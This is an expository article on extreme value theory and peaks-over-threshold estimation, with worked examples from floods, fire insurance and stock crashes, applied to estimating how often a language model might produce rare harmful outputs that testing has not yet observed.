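# Extreme value theory as a way to bound AI harms that have not yet been observed

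## What testing can show about a harm that has not yet happened

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates how often events larger than any on record will occur. Hydrologists use it to decide how high to build a dike against floods larger than any recorded, and banks use it to estimate losses worse than any they have suffered. Since 2025 researchers have also applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots, to estimate how often a model might produce a harmful output in public use that it never produced in testing, such as usable instructions for making a poison gas. Ordinary testing has trouble with such events, as a few lines of algebra show.

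Take a developer who sends a model 3,000 test queries before release and finds no harmful output among the replies. Write p for the probability that a query produces one. If the test queries are independent draws from the same pool that users' queries will come from, the probability that n of them in a row all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a large p that probability is tiny, so a clean run is good evidence against a large p. The usual convention is to rule out every p under which the clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest p that survives solves

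(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 queries without a failure, for example, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. The 95% describes the procedure, which sets the limit below the true rate at most about one time in twenty.

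Medicine has used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who claimed zero mortality, or even zero complications, based on a finite series of operations. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety staff apply it, under regulatory requirements, to side effects that did not appear in a trial.

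A limit of 1 in 1,000 may sound comfortable, but over a million queries it still allows 1,000 harmful outputs. The true rate may of course be far lower, or zero. The trouble is that 3,000 clean replies are what one would expect to see under a wide range of true rates, and those rates have very different consequences after release:

| True rate per query | Chance that 3,000 tests are all clean | Expected harmful outputs in a million queries | Chance of at least one in a million queries |
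|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 100 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 99.97% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

The expected count and the probability in the last two columns are easy to confuse. At a rate of one in a million, a million queries yield one harmful output on average, but some batches of a million will have none and others two or three. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The expected count and the probability are nearly equal only when both are well below one, as in the bottom row.

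Real deployments handle more than a million queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that at such volumes even rare worst-case behaviour will occur. With a billion queries a day, a rate of one in a billion produces one harmful output a day on average. To support a rate that low using the rule of three, a developer would need three billion tests with no harmful output.

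The expected number of failures is the number of queries times the probability of failure, so even a small difference in that probability between two models produces a gap in expected failures that grows with use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that models with comparable benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures in deployment. Because the total depends on what counts as a failure, the paper gives its projections under three definitions. The narrowest covers only harmful outputs, and the widest adds non-refusals and gibberish.

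This arithmetic is, if anything, optimistic, because it assumes that test queries resemble the queries users will send, and often they do not. Jones and colleagues point out that even if a developer fixed this mismatch completely, the gap between the number of test queries and the number of deployment queries would remain. The arithmetic still holds when some queries are far more dangerous than others, as long as each query is a fresh random draw and gets one reply, because p is then the average risk over the pool.

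### The precedent in safety-critical software

Engineers who build software for aircraft and reactors faced the same problem decades earlier. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) starts from the requirement most often quoted for civil airliners, fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. The requirement formally excluded software faults, which Littlewood and Strigini thought unreasonable. The limit is less extreme than it looks, because it still leaves a probability of about 0.1 that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft will have at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

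They then asked what a test of t₀ hours without failure should lead an observer to believe, if that observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate λ. They represented "no opinion" by giving every value of λ equal weight. Each value then gains or loses weight according to how probable it makes t₀ clean hours, which is e^(−λt₀). Averaging the probability of surviving t further hours over these new weights gives

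R(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) · t₀ e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

At t = t₀ this probability is one half, so a clean test supports even odds of one more clean stretch of the same length, and lower odds of a longer one. For a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours, the observer needs 10⁹ failure-free hours, or more than 100,000 years. By the same formula, the model with 3,000 clean queries has even odds of getting through the next 3,000 without a failure, and about a 0.3% chance of getting through the next million.

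Developers know something about how they built a system, so they start with some opinion of its reliability, and Littlewood and Strigini grant that the equal-weights assumption is rather unrealistic. But in their worked example, testing adds little to that opinion. Suppose the target is a median time to failure of 10⁶ hours and the test covers 10³. In one of the cases they compute, an observer who ends up with the required 50% belief that the system will survive 10⁶ hours must have started at 46%, so the test added only four percentage points. Almost all the confidence came from the prior belief, which has to rest on other evidence, and they found the track records of development methods too thin to support it.

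In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long such tests would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers with a single copy would wait 1,141,550 years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli remark that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies. One failure is also poor evidence, because a tester who stops there and accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a good system will pass a system ten times worse about half the time. Reducing that chance to a percent or two requires three observed failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

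A long cycle of testing and repair gets further than a single clean run, because developers can fix the faults that testing finds, but reliability improves more and more slowly. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the accumulated test time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Faults that often cause failures are found and fixed early, so those that remain rarely cause them. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

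Regulators and standards bodies have adapted to the limits of testing. The guidance for airliner software sets no numerical target for software errors, on the ground that no available method could show that a product had met one. UK nuclear guidelines never accepted a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, which pushes designers towards separate backup mechanisms. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, acknowledges that probabilistic testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes.

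These results set no fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that even friendly readers had credited them with a hard limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. They had shown how much failure-free operation a given claim needs, and whether that much is practical depends on the system. Computers had become so much faster and cheaper that very long simulated tests were now feasible. Littlewood and Strigini argued that once the sample is large enough, the doubt shifts to other questions, such as whether the test oracle, the mechanism that decides if an output is correct, can be trusted.

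That seems to fit language models rather well. Three million test queries, enough to bring the rule-of-three limit down to one in a million, are probably within a large developer's budget. But researchers often use another model to grade the replies, as Angell and colleagues do. If the grading model misses half of the harmful outputs, the limit doubles. If it misses one kind of harm entirely, a clean run provides no evidence about that kind. Three million queries is also small compared with a day's traffic.

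### Near misses, and how to extrapolate from them

Counting failures discards most of what a test could reveal. If a query would draw dangerous instructions from the model once in fifty attempts, a single test will usually record a pass, just as it would for a query the model always refuses. To use the difference between such queries, an analyst applying extreme value theory measures how close each one came to failure and extrapolates from those that came closest.

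Extreme value theory needs a quantity that comes in degrees, and in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini saw none in software. An engineer can test a beam with more load than it will meet in service, because load is a single scale and more of it is worse. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that software fails through "specific, non-obvious combinations of events", with no identifiable stress factor that testers could increase. Language models may be a partial exception. Their replies vary at random, so a fixed query has a definite probability of producing a given behaviour. Jones and colleagues use this elicitation probability as the graded measure.

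River floods are the method's original setting. A gauge beside a dike that has never overflowed still records the highest water level of each year, say for 100 years. The tail of the distribution of these yearly levels contains the rare, extreme values. The survival function S(x) is the probability that a year's highest level exceeds x, and it falls towards zero as x rises. Conversely, a quantile is the level that corresponds to a stated probability. For example, the 0.99 quantile is the level that the water exceeds in one year out of 100 on average.

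Estimating the 0.9 quantile from this record is interpolation, because the answer lies inside the range of the data. About ten of the hundred years will lie above it, so it can be read roughly off the sorted list. Estimating the level with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is extrapolation, because that level almost certainly lies beyond the highest mark in the record. Counting fails here, since the observed share of years above the highest mark is zero. The rule of three is little better, because a century without a flood above some height shows only that such a flood has less than about a 3% chance each year, whether that height is ten centimetres above the highest mark or ten metres.

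To estimate rarer levels, the analyst has to extend the curve beyond the observed data. Suppose the water exceeds 5 metres one year in ten and 6 metres one year in a hundred, so that a level ten times rarer is one metre higher. If every further tenfold step also adds a metre, the 1-in-10,000 level is 8 metres. If each step adds half as much again as the step before, it is 9.75 metres. If each step adds only half as much as the step before, it is 6.75 metres, and the water can never pass 7 metres. All three curves go through the same two observed points, but the levels they give the dike builder differ by up to three metres.

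Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a public account of the work by Jones and colleagues, compares the extrapolation to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold the water is further down. The analogy is fair, and it also illustrates the method's weak point. In summer, many lakes have a layer some metres down where the temperature drops abruptly, and readings taken above that layer don't reveal the drop. Butler and Finelli had earlier raised the same concern about reliability models. They argued that there is little reason to believe a model that is accurate at moderate failure rates stays accurate at extremely low ones, and that no practical experiment can check.

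Extreme value theory offers a partial answer to this, which hydrologists and later financial analysts developed into working tools. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold approximately follow a curve from a single family, the generalized Pareto distribution, and the approximation improves as the threshold rises. All three extensions of the flood curve belong to this family, so the analyst can estimate the curve's shape from the highest observations instead of choosing it by taste. The theorem behind this result does not guarantee that a particular threshold is high enough for the approximation to hold.

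## How peaks-over-threshold estimates a tail

The peaks-over-threshold method fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the observations above a high threshold, then uses it to estimate the probability of values larger than any observed. The theorem that justifies the method dates from the 1970s and requires the same condition as an older theorem about maxima, which is easier to start with.

### The two theorems

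Let Mₙ be the largest of n independent observations X₁, …, Xₙ from one distribution. As n grows, Mₙ approaches the highest value the distribution allows, or grows without bound if there is no such value, so its distribution does not settle into a stable shape. The distribution of the rescaled maximum (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ may settle, where bₙ and aₙ > 0 are numbers that depend on n. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if the rescaled maximum has a limiting distribution that is not concentrated at a single point, that distribution must be of the Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull type.

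In symbols, write F(x) for the probability that one observation is at most x. The maximum is at most x only if all n observations are, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. Suppose there are sequences aₙ and bₙ for which

P((Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ ≤ x) = F(aₙx + bₙ)ⁿ → H(x),

where H does not pile all its probability on a single point. Then, as Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005) set out in *Maxima and Worst Cases*, H must belong to one family, apart from a shift and a change of scale:

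H(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)), for 1 + ξx > 0.

Positive values of the shape parameter ξ give the Fréchet form, and negative values give the Weibull form. As ξ approaches 0, the expression becomes exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel form.

The exponential distribution, with survival function e^(−x), is a simple test case. The probability that the largest of n observations is at most x + ln n is (1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ, which approaches the Gumbel distribution exp(−e^(−x)) as n grows. The normalizing constants are therefore aₙ = 1 and bₙ = ln n. Because ln 10 is about 2.3, the typical maximum rises by about 2.3 each time the sample grows tenfold.

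The result for maxima resembles the central limit theorem, which guarantees a normal limit for averages of independent draws from any distribution with a finite variance. But the result for maxima only restricts what the limit can be, if there is one.

For the second theorem, call the amount by which an observation exceeds a threshold u its excess. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem makes precise how excesses approach the generalized Pareto distribution. Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005), in *The Peaks–over–Thresholds (POT) Method*, state it as follows. There is a positive scale σ, which depends on u, such that

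P(X − u > y | X > u) → (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

as u approaches the upper end of the distribution. The largest gap between the two sides, over all possible y, shrinks to zero. At ξ = 0 the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σ). The theorem holds if and only if the rescaled maxima converge, and ξ is the same number in both.

A short calculation shows why the two results share their ξ. Write S(x) = 1 − F(x) for the survival function. When S(x) is small, F(x)ⁿ is close to exp(−n·S(x)). Comparing this with the formula for H gives

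n·S(bₙ + aₙx) → (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ).

Setting x = 0 in n·S(bₙ + aₙx) → (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ) gives n·S(bₙ) → 1. Dividing the first limit by the second gives S(bₙ + aₙx)/S(bₙ) → (1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ). The left-hand side is the probability that an observation already above bₙ exceeds it by more than aₙx. The limit is therefore the generalized Pareto curve, with bₙ as the threshold and aₙ as the scale.

### When the condition fails, and when convergence is slow

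The shared condition is that the rescaled maxima have a limit. For ξ > 0, Gnedenko showed in 1943 that this holds exactly when the survival function equals x^(−1/ξ) times a slowly varying factor L(x), meaning that L(tx)/L(x) approaches 1 for every fixed t > 0 as x grows. The tail must therefore fall roughly like a power of x. Embrechts and colleagues note that essentially all the common continuous distributions in insurance and risk management satisfy the shared condition for some ξ.

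Exceptions are easy to construct. Take the number of throws of a die up to the first six. Someone who has thrown u times without a six has the same chances as at the start, so the excesses have the same distribution at every threshold. They are always whole numbers of throws, so their distribution never approaches the continuous generalized Pareto curve. If the probability of exceeding x is S(x) = 1/ln x, half of the observations above any threshold u also exceed u², so half of those above a million exceed a trillion. No rescaling makes the distribution of these excesses converge to a generalized Pareto curve. The tail S(x) = exp(−x − sin x) is smooth, but it alternates forever between falling faster and slower, so the distribution of the excesses keeps changing as the threshold rises.

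Ordinary distributions can cause trouble too, because the theorem describes a limit and the analyst has a finite threshold. The standard example is the normal distribution, whose limiting shape is ξ = 0. Belzile and Davison (2026) explain in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* that the shape approaches zero so slowly that it is negative for all practical purposes, and analysts who fit the curve to normal data get negative values. Their formula for the local shape at a finite threshold gives about −0.20 for a normal distribution at the level that one observation in 20 exceeds, and still about −0.04 at the level that one in a million exceeds.

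Slow convergence can make extrapolations inaccurate. If an analyst uses the limit ξ = 0 to fit an exponential tail to the top 5% of a very large normal sample, the extrapolated one-in-a-million level is about 6.2 standard deviations above the mean, when the true level is about 4.8. Estimating ξ from the data reduces the error, though the estimate then describes the tail near the threshold and not necessarily further out. Belzile and Davison think the main question is whether the generalized Pareto curve extrapolates usefully to the levels an application needs, so in their view slow convergence doesn't by itself rule out the method.

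### What the shape parameter means

The shape parameter determines how quickly levels rise as events become rarer. On a generalized Pareto tail, each tenfold step in rarity adds 10^ξ times as much height as the step before. The three ways of extending the flood record described earlier correspond to the three signs of ξ:

| Shape parameter | Kind of tail | Common distributions | In the flood example | Level with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 |
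|---|---|---|---|---|
| ξ > 0 | Heavy: falls like a power of x | Pareto, Student's t, Cauchy | ξ ≈ 0.18, each step half as large again | 9.75 m |
| ξ = 0 | Roughly exponential | Exponential, normal, gamma, lognormal | Every step equal | 8 m |
| ξ < 0 | Ends at an upper limit | Uniform, beta | ξ ≈ −0.30, each step half the last | 6.75 m |

The grouping of distributions follows *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series* (McNeil and Frey, 1999), a paper on stock-market losses. When ξ is negative, the upper limit is u − σ/ξ, which is 7 metres in the flood example.

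When ξ is positive, the average of Xᵏ is infinite for any k of at least 1/ξ. The variance is therefore infinite when ξ is 0.5 or more, and methods that rely on a finite variance break down. Large insurance claims come close to this boundary. Embrechts and colleagues fitted the method to 2,167 Danish fire losses of more than one million kroner from 1980 to 1990, which McNeil (1997) had analysed in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*. With a threshold of 10 million kroner and 109 losses above it, they estimated ξ at 0.497.

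### From a threshold to a return level

To estimate a tail, the analyst chooses a threshold, fits σ and ξ to the excesses, calculates how often observations pass the threshold, and solves for the level that observations exceed at a chosen frequency. In its basic form, the method assumes that the observations are independent and that the process producing them is stationary, meaning it does not change over time.

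The threshold is hard to choose. If it is too low, ordinary observations that need not follow the generalized Pareto curve distort the fit. If it is too high, few excesses remain and the estimates become erratic. Belzile and Davison advise keeping at least 20 or so excesses. They also warn against always using a fixed share of the data, such as the top 5%, because a larger sample should use a smaller share.

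Two plots help with the choice. Both rely on a convenient property of the generalized Pareto family. If the excesses above u follow it with shape ξ and scale σ, the excesses above any higher threshold v follow it too, with the same shape and with scale σ + ξ(v − u). For ξ < 1 the average excess above v is then

e(v) = (σ + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ),

which is a straight line in v with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). To draw a mean-excess plot, the analyst calculates the average excess at many thresholds and looks for the point beyond which the plot is roughly straight. The line climbs when the tail is heavy, stays level when it is exponential and falls when there is an upper limit. For a stability plot, the analyst refits the model at each threshold and looks for the point beyond which the estimate of ξ stops drifting. At high thresholds both plots jump about, since each point there averages only a handful of observations.

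Choosing the threshold takes judgement, and experts can disagree widely. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing one and illustrated many of them on 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua, recorded between 1878 and 2016. The mean-excess plot seemed to settle at around 50 mm. An automated version of that plot gave 13.58 mm, the lowest candidate threshold, with 663 excesses above it. A method based on the intervals between wet days gave about 25 mm, with 271 excesses, and another gave 47.6 mm, with 54 excesses.

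An estimated extreme level can depend less on the threshold than the fitted parameters do. On the Padua data, the maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ varied considerably with the threshold, but the estimated 100-year rainfall stayed roughly constant because the scale parameter changed to compensate. McNeil and Frey found something similar when they simulated samples of 1,000 from a heavy-tailed distribution, a Student's t with four degrees of freedom, and estimated the level that one observation in 100 exceeds. The error was lowest with about 100 excesses and changed little with the number of excesses once it passed 50. That level lies within the range of a sample of 1,000, so the simulation is an easier test than extrapolating far beyond the data.

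Fitting σ and ξ is more routine. For k excesses y₁, …, yₖ, the usual choice is maximum likelihood, which means taking the values under which the observed excesses would have been most probable. These are the values that maximise

−k ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ ln(1 + ξyᵢ/σ).

If the analyst fixes ξ at 0, the best σ is the average excess. The standard large-sample theory for these estimates applies when ξ is above −1/2.

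The exceedance rate ζ is the share of all observations that lie above the threshold, k/n. An observation exceeds a level x above u only if it passes u, which has probability ζ, and then exceeds u by more than x − u. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

P(X > x) = ζ (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The return level for m observations is the x that makes this probability 1/m, so that one observation in m exceeds it on average. Setting the right-hand side to 1/m and rearranging gives (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ) = (mζ)^ξ, and hence

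x = u + (σ/ξ)[(mζ)^ξ − 1].

As ξ approaches 0, this becomes x = u + σ ln(mζ). Here mζ is the expected number of exceedances among m observations, so x is the level that one in every mζ exceedances surpasses on average.

For example, suppose an analyst has 10,000 observations, of which 500 lie above the threshold, and estimates ξ = 0. The exceedance rate ζ is 0.05, so the analyst expects 50,000 exceedances among a million observations. The level that only one of them is expected to pass is σ ln 50,000 above the threshold, or about 10.8σ. The sample only covers events as rare as about one in 10,000, so this estimate extrapolates by a factor of 100. At that distance, the result depends heavily on the shape parameter. The same formula gives 4.4σ above the threshold with ξ = −0.2 and 38.5σ with ξ = 0.2.

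### Daily rainfall in south-west England

A record of daily rainfall at a site in south-west England, covering 17,531 days from 1914 to 1962, has become a teaching example, partly through a 2001 textbook by the statistician Stuart Coles. OpenTURNS's *Estimate a GPD on the daily rainfall data*, part of the documentation for an open-source statistics library, works through the whole procedure on this record.

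The mean-excess plot is roughly straight from about 30 mm, then drops sharply at higher thresholds. Only six days in the record were wetter than 60 mm, too few for a meaningful fit, so OpenTURNS uses 30 mm even though the drop could suggest the higher threshold. The stability plots are consistent with that choice. About 152 days exceeded 30 mm, so ζ, the fraction of days above the threshold, is about 0.0087.

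The fit gives σ = 7.446 mm and ξ = 0.184, a moderately heavy tail. As a check against the same data, the fitted curve predicts that about seven of the 152 wettest days exceeded 60 mm, close to the six that did.

For a 100-year return level m is 36,500 days, so mζ is about 316. Putting this into the formula gives

x = 30 + (7.446/0.184)(316^0.184 − 1) ≈ 106 mm.

The same fit gives a 10-year level of 66 mm. OpenTURNS gives a 95% confidence interval of 65 to 147 mm for the 100-year level, so even a forecast only about twice as long as the record is rough. The chance of at least one day above the 100-year level in any particular century is about 63%, the same as the chance of at least one one-in-a-million failure in a million queries.

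### Annual maxima and the crash of 1987

The older way to estimate a return level applies the theorem on maxima directly. The analyst cuts the record into equal blocks, usually years, keeps the largest value from each, and fits the family H(x) to these maxima with a location μ, a scale and the shape ξ. Choosing the block length involves the same tradeoff between bias and variance, because longer blocks bring the maxima closer to the theoretical limit but leave fewer of them to fit.

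Embrechts and colleagues illustrate this with the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, as it stood on the evening of Friday 16 October 1987. From 6,985 daily returns since 1960, they took the largest one-day percentage fall in each of the 28 years. Fitting these 28 maxima gave ξ = 0.334, scale 0.672 and location 1.975. They then estimated a 2.7% chance that the next year would bring a one-day fall larger than any since 1960, and a 40-year return level of 6.83%, only slightly worse than the record fall of 6.68% in 1962.

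On the following Monday the index fell by about 20%. On the fitted curve, a fall of that size has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. Either the market was extremely unlucky or the true tail was heavier than the fitted one. The crash hints at a heavier tail, but 28 maxima are far too few to be sure.

Keeping one value a year also throws away useful information. The index lost 9.21% over the week that ended on 16 October, but only Friday's fall of 5.25% entered the analysis. A fall of only 1.25% was also included because it was the worst day of 1964. *Peaks-over-threshold* would keep several bad days from a turbulent year and none from a calm one. *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2016) reports wide agreement among statisticians that the threshold approach uses data more efficiently. Climatologists nevertheless often prefer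 block maxima, because they may need to repeat an analysis at hundreds of thousands of locations and would have to choose a threshold at each. Annual maxima are also less affected by clusters of bad days.

### Daily losses on the S&P 500

Clusters are a serious problem in financial data because turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days. McNeil and Frey dealt with this before applying extreme value theory. They fitted a GARCH model, which forecasts each day's volatility from the previous day's volatility and the size of its price movement. Then they divided each day's unexpected loss by that day's forecast volatility. The results, called residuals, measure losses relative to what was normal at the time. In their tests, the residuals behaved much more like independent draws than the raw returns did.

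They illustrated the method with a 1,000-day stretch that includes the 1987 crash. Taking the 100 largest residual losses put the threshold at 1.215, with ξ = 0.224 and σ = 0.568. For the loss that one day in 100 exceeds, m is 100 and ζ is 0.1, so the return level is

1.215 + (0.568/0.224)(10^0.224 − 1) ≈ 2.93.

If the forecast volatility for tomorrow is 1%, the one-in-100 loss is about 2.9%, plus a small adjustment for the expected return. A normal distribution would give a multiplier of 2.33 instead of 2.93. For a one-in-10,000 loss, the multiplier is about 10.6, compared with 3.7 under a normal distribution. For the index's gains, McNeil and Frey estimated ξ = −0.096, which implies a tail with an upper limit, unlike the tail of losses, but the estimate was close enough to zero to leave the sign in doubt.

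McNeil and Frey then tested the method on historical data. On each of 7,414 trading days between 1960 and 1993, they refitted the model to the previous 1,000 days and forecast the level that the next day's loss had a 1% chance of exceeding. Losses should have exceeded the forecast on about 74 days. They did so on 73, compared with 104 when the model assumed normal residuals. McNeil and Frey repeated the comparison on four other series (a German share index, BMW shares, the exchange rate between the dollar and the pound, and gold). Across the five series and three probability levels (5%, 1% and 0.5%), a statistical test rejected their method in none of the 15 cases and the normal version in 11.

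The forecasts of how large losses would be on the worst days were less accurate. When losses on the S&P 500 passed the 1% forecast, they were larger on average than the fitted tail implied, and a test also rejected the fit for these losses. The backtest also covers only moderately rare events. Each 1,000-day window has about five observations above even the 0.5% level, so the good results show that the curve fits near the edge of the data but don't test the one-in-10,000 figure.

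## How uncertain an extrapolated tail is, and when it is a bound

A developer who fits a tail to test results could report any of three numbers as a "bound" on a rare harm. The point estimate is the level or probability given by the best-fitting curve, and the true value may easily be higher. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is more cautious. If the tail follows a generalized Pareto curve above the threshold, the true value exceeds this upper end only about one time in forty. The strictest is a limit that holds for every distribution in a stated class, which may be narrow or include all distributions. On the same data, these numbers can differ by a factor of hundreds or more.

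### How error in the shape parameter grows

For k exceedances, the large-sample standard error of the maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ is

(1 + ξ)/√k,

as long as ξ is above −1/2. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, uses this formula to work out how many test prompts a comparison of two models' tails needs. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many exceedances.

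The earlier example had 10,000 observations, 500 of them above the threshold, and an estimated ξ of 0. The standard error of ξ is 1/√500, or about 0.045, so its 95% interval is roughly 0 ± 0.09. With ξ = 0, the return-level formula puts the once-in-a-million level 10.8σ above the threshold. With ξ = −0.09 the level drops to 6.9σ, and with ξ = 0.09 it rises to 18.3σ.

The estimate of σ also has an error, about 6% here, but it partly cancels the error in ξ, because a sample that makes ξ come out too high usually makes σ come out too low, much as the scale compensated for the shape in the Padua rainfall data. Allowing for both errors gives an interval of about 7.5σ to 16.6σ.

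The interval widens as the extrapolation lengthens. If the interval for ξ is 0 ± δ and σ stays fixed, the upper level divided by the lower level is exactly (mζ)^δ, where mζ is again the expected number of exceedances among m observations. With δ = 0.09, each further tenfold step in rarity multiplies that ratio by about 1.23:

| Rarity of the event | Level if ξ = −0.09 | Level if ξ = 0 | Level if ξ = 0.09 | Upper level ÷ lower level |
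|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.3σ | 3.9σ | 4.7σ | 1.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.8σ | 6.2σ | 8.3σ | 1.7 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.9σ | 10.8σ | 18.3σ | 2.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 8.9σ | 17.7σ | 43.7σ | 4.9 |

In safety work, the analyst often starts with a fixed harmful level and wants to know the probability of reaching it. Suppose the harm begins 10.8σ above the threshold and the point estimate of its probability is one in a million. If ξ is really 0.09, the probability is about 26 in a million. If ξ is −0.09, the tail ends 11.1σ above the threshold and the probability is practically zero. An error in ξ that looks small can therefore make the estimate too low by a factor of 26, or too high by a much larger factor.

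The usual interval, an estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, does not show this lopsidedness. For example, the 100-year rainfall in south-west England is estimated at 106 mm, with a symmetric interval of 65 to 147 mm. An interval based on the profile likelihood can extend further upwards than downwards. To compute it, the analyst takes each candidate return level, finds the σ and ξ that fit the data best while giving exactly that level, and keeps the candidate if the fit is not much worse than the best fit overall.

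Confidence intervals can be wide even without extrapolation. In *Extreme Value Theory as a Risk Management Tool*, Embrechts, Resnick and Samorodnitsky (1999) analysed 8,043 industrial fire insurance claims. They estimated the claim size that one claim in 1,000 exceeds. The estimate settled between 1,400 and 1,500, in the units of the data, but the symmetric 95% intervals ran from 500 to about 2,200. About eight claims in a sample of this size should exceed that level, so the estimate was still within the range of the data.

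An analyst can get a much narrower interval by assuming in advance that ξ is 0. In the example with 500 exceedances, this leaves only the error in σ and puts the once-in-a-million level between 9.9σ and 11.8σ. The data are the same, so all the added precision comes from the assumption, which can be seriously misleading. Merz (2022), in *Understanding Heavy Tails of Flood Peak Distributions*, notes that flood peaks often have tails heavier than exponential, that ignoring this underestimates the chance of extreme floods, and that the heaviness is very difficult to predict.

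### Danish fire losses

These calculations take the threshold as given. In his study of large fire losses in Denmark, McNeil measured how much the answer depends on that choice. His version of the data had 2,156 losses, adjusted to 1985 prices. The table gives his estimates, in millions of kroner, of the loss that one fire in 200, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 exceeds:

| Model | Losses used | ξ (standard error) | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
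|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 4 | 362 | 0.72 (0.09) | 46.3 | 147 | 770 |
| Threshold 5 | 254 | 0.63 (0.10) | 43.4 | 122 | 524 |
| Threshold 10 | 109 | 0.50 (0.14) | 40.4 | 95 | 306 |
| Threshold 20 | 36 | 0.68 (0.28) | 38.4 | 103 | 477 |
| Threshold 10, largest loss removed | 108 | 0.39 (0.13) | 37.1 | 77 | 201 |
| Threshold 10, one loss of 350 added | 110 | 0.60 (0.15) | 44.2 | 118 | 469 |
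| Lognormal curve, all data | 2,156 | | 35.6 | 82 | 239 |
| Ordinary Pareto curve, all data | 2,156 | | 66.0 | 235 | 1,453 |

The sample contains about eleven losses of the one-in-200 size, so the choice of threshold hardly affects that estimate. For the one-in-10,000 loss, which is about five times rarer than the data can cover, lowering the threshold from 10 to 4 makes the estimate two and a half times as large. Sampling error in ξ would produce an even larger spread. At a threshold of 10, the 95% interval for ξ is about 0.50 ± 0.28. With σ held fixed, moving ξ from the bottom of that interval to the top raises the estimated one-in-10,000 loss from about 100 million to about 1,150 million.

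A single fire can change the estimate nearly as much as the choice of threshold does. Removing the largest recorded loss, 263 million kroner, lowers the one-in-10,000 estimate from 306 to 201 million, while adding a loss of 350 million to the full record raises it to 469 million. Adding or deleting smaller losses has much less effect. McNeil concluded that analysts should check the accuracy of their largest observations and be wary of discarding them as outliers.

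In *Discussion of the Danish Data on Large Fire Insurance Losses*, Resnick pointed to several other statistical techniques that support McNeil's conclusions. This agreement makes a fitting mistake less likely, but every method relied on the same few large fires.

McNeil also described how commercial interests can influence the choice of threshold. An insurer that wants to be safe might set it at 4, which gives higher prices but fits the largest losses a little less well. An insurer competing to sell policies has a reason to prefer 10, which gives lower prices and a better fit. Both choices are statistically defensible, so a reader who sees only the final number can't tell which motive led to it. A developer who has to show that a model is safe enough to release would have a similar incentive to prefer the threshold that gives the lower risk estimate.

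### What observations can rule out without assumptions

The fitted curve gave an upper limit of 26 in a million for the probability of reaching the level 10.8σ above the threshold. If none of the 10,000 observations reached that level, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 300 in a million. Using near misses therefore appears to lower the limit more than tenfold, but this improvement depends entirely on the assumption that the tail is regular.

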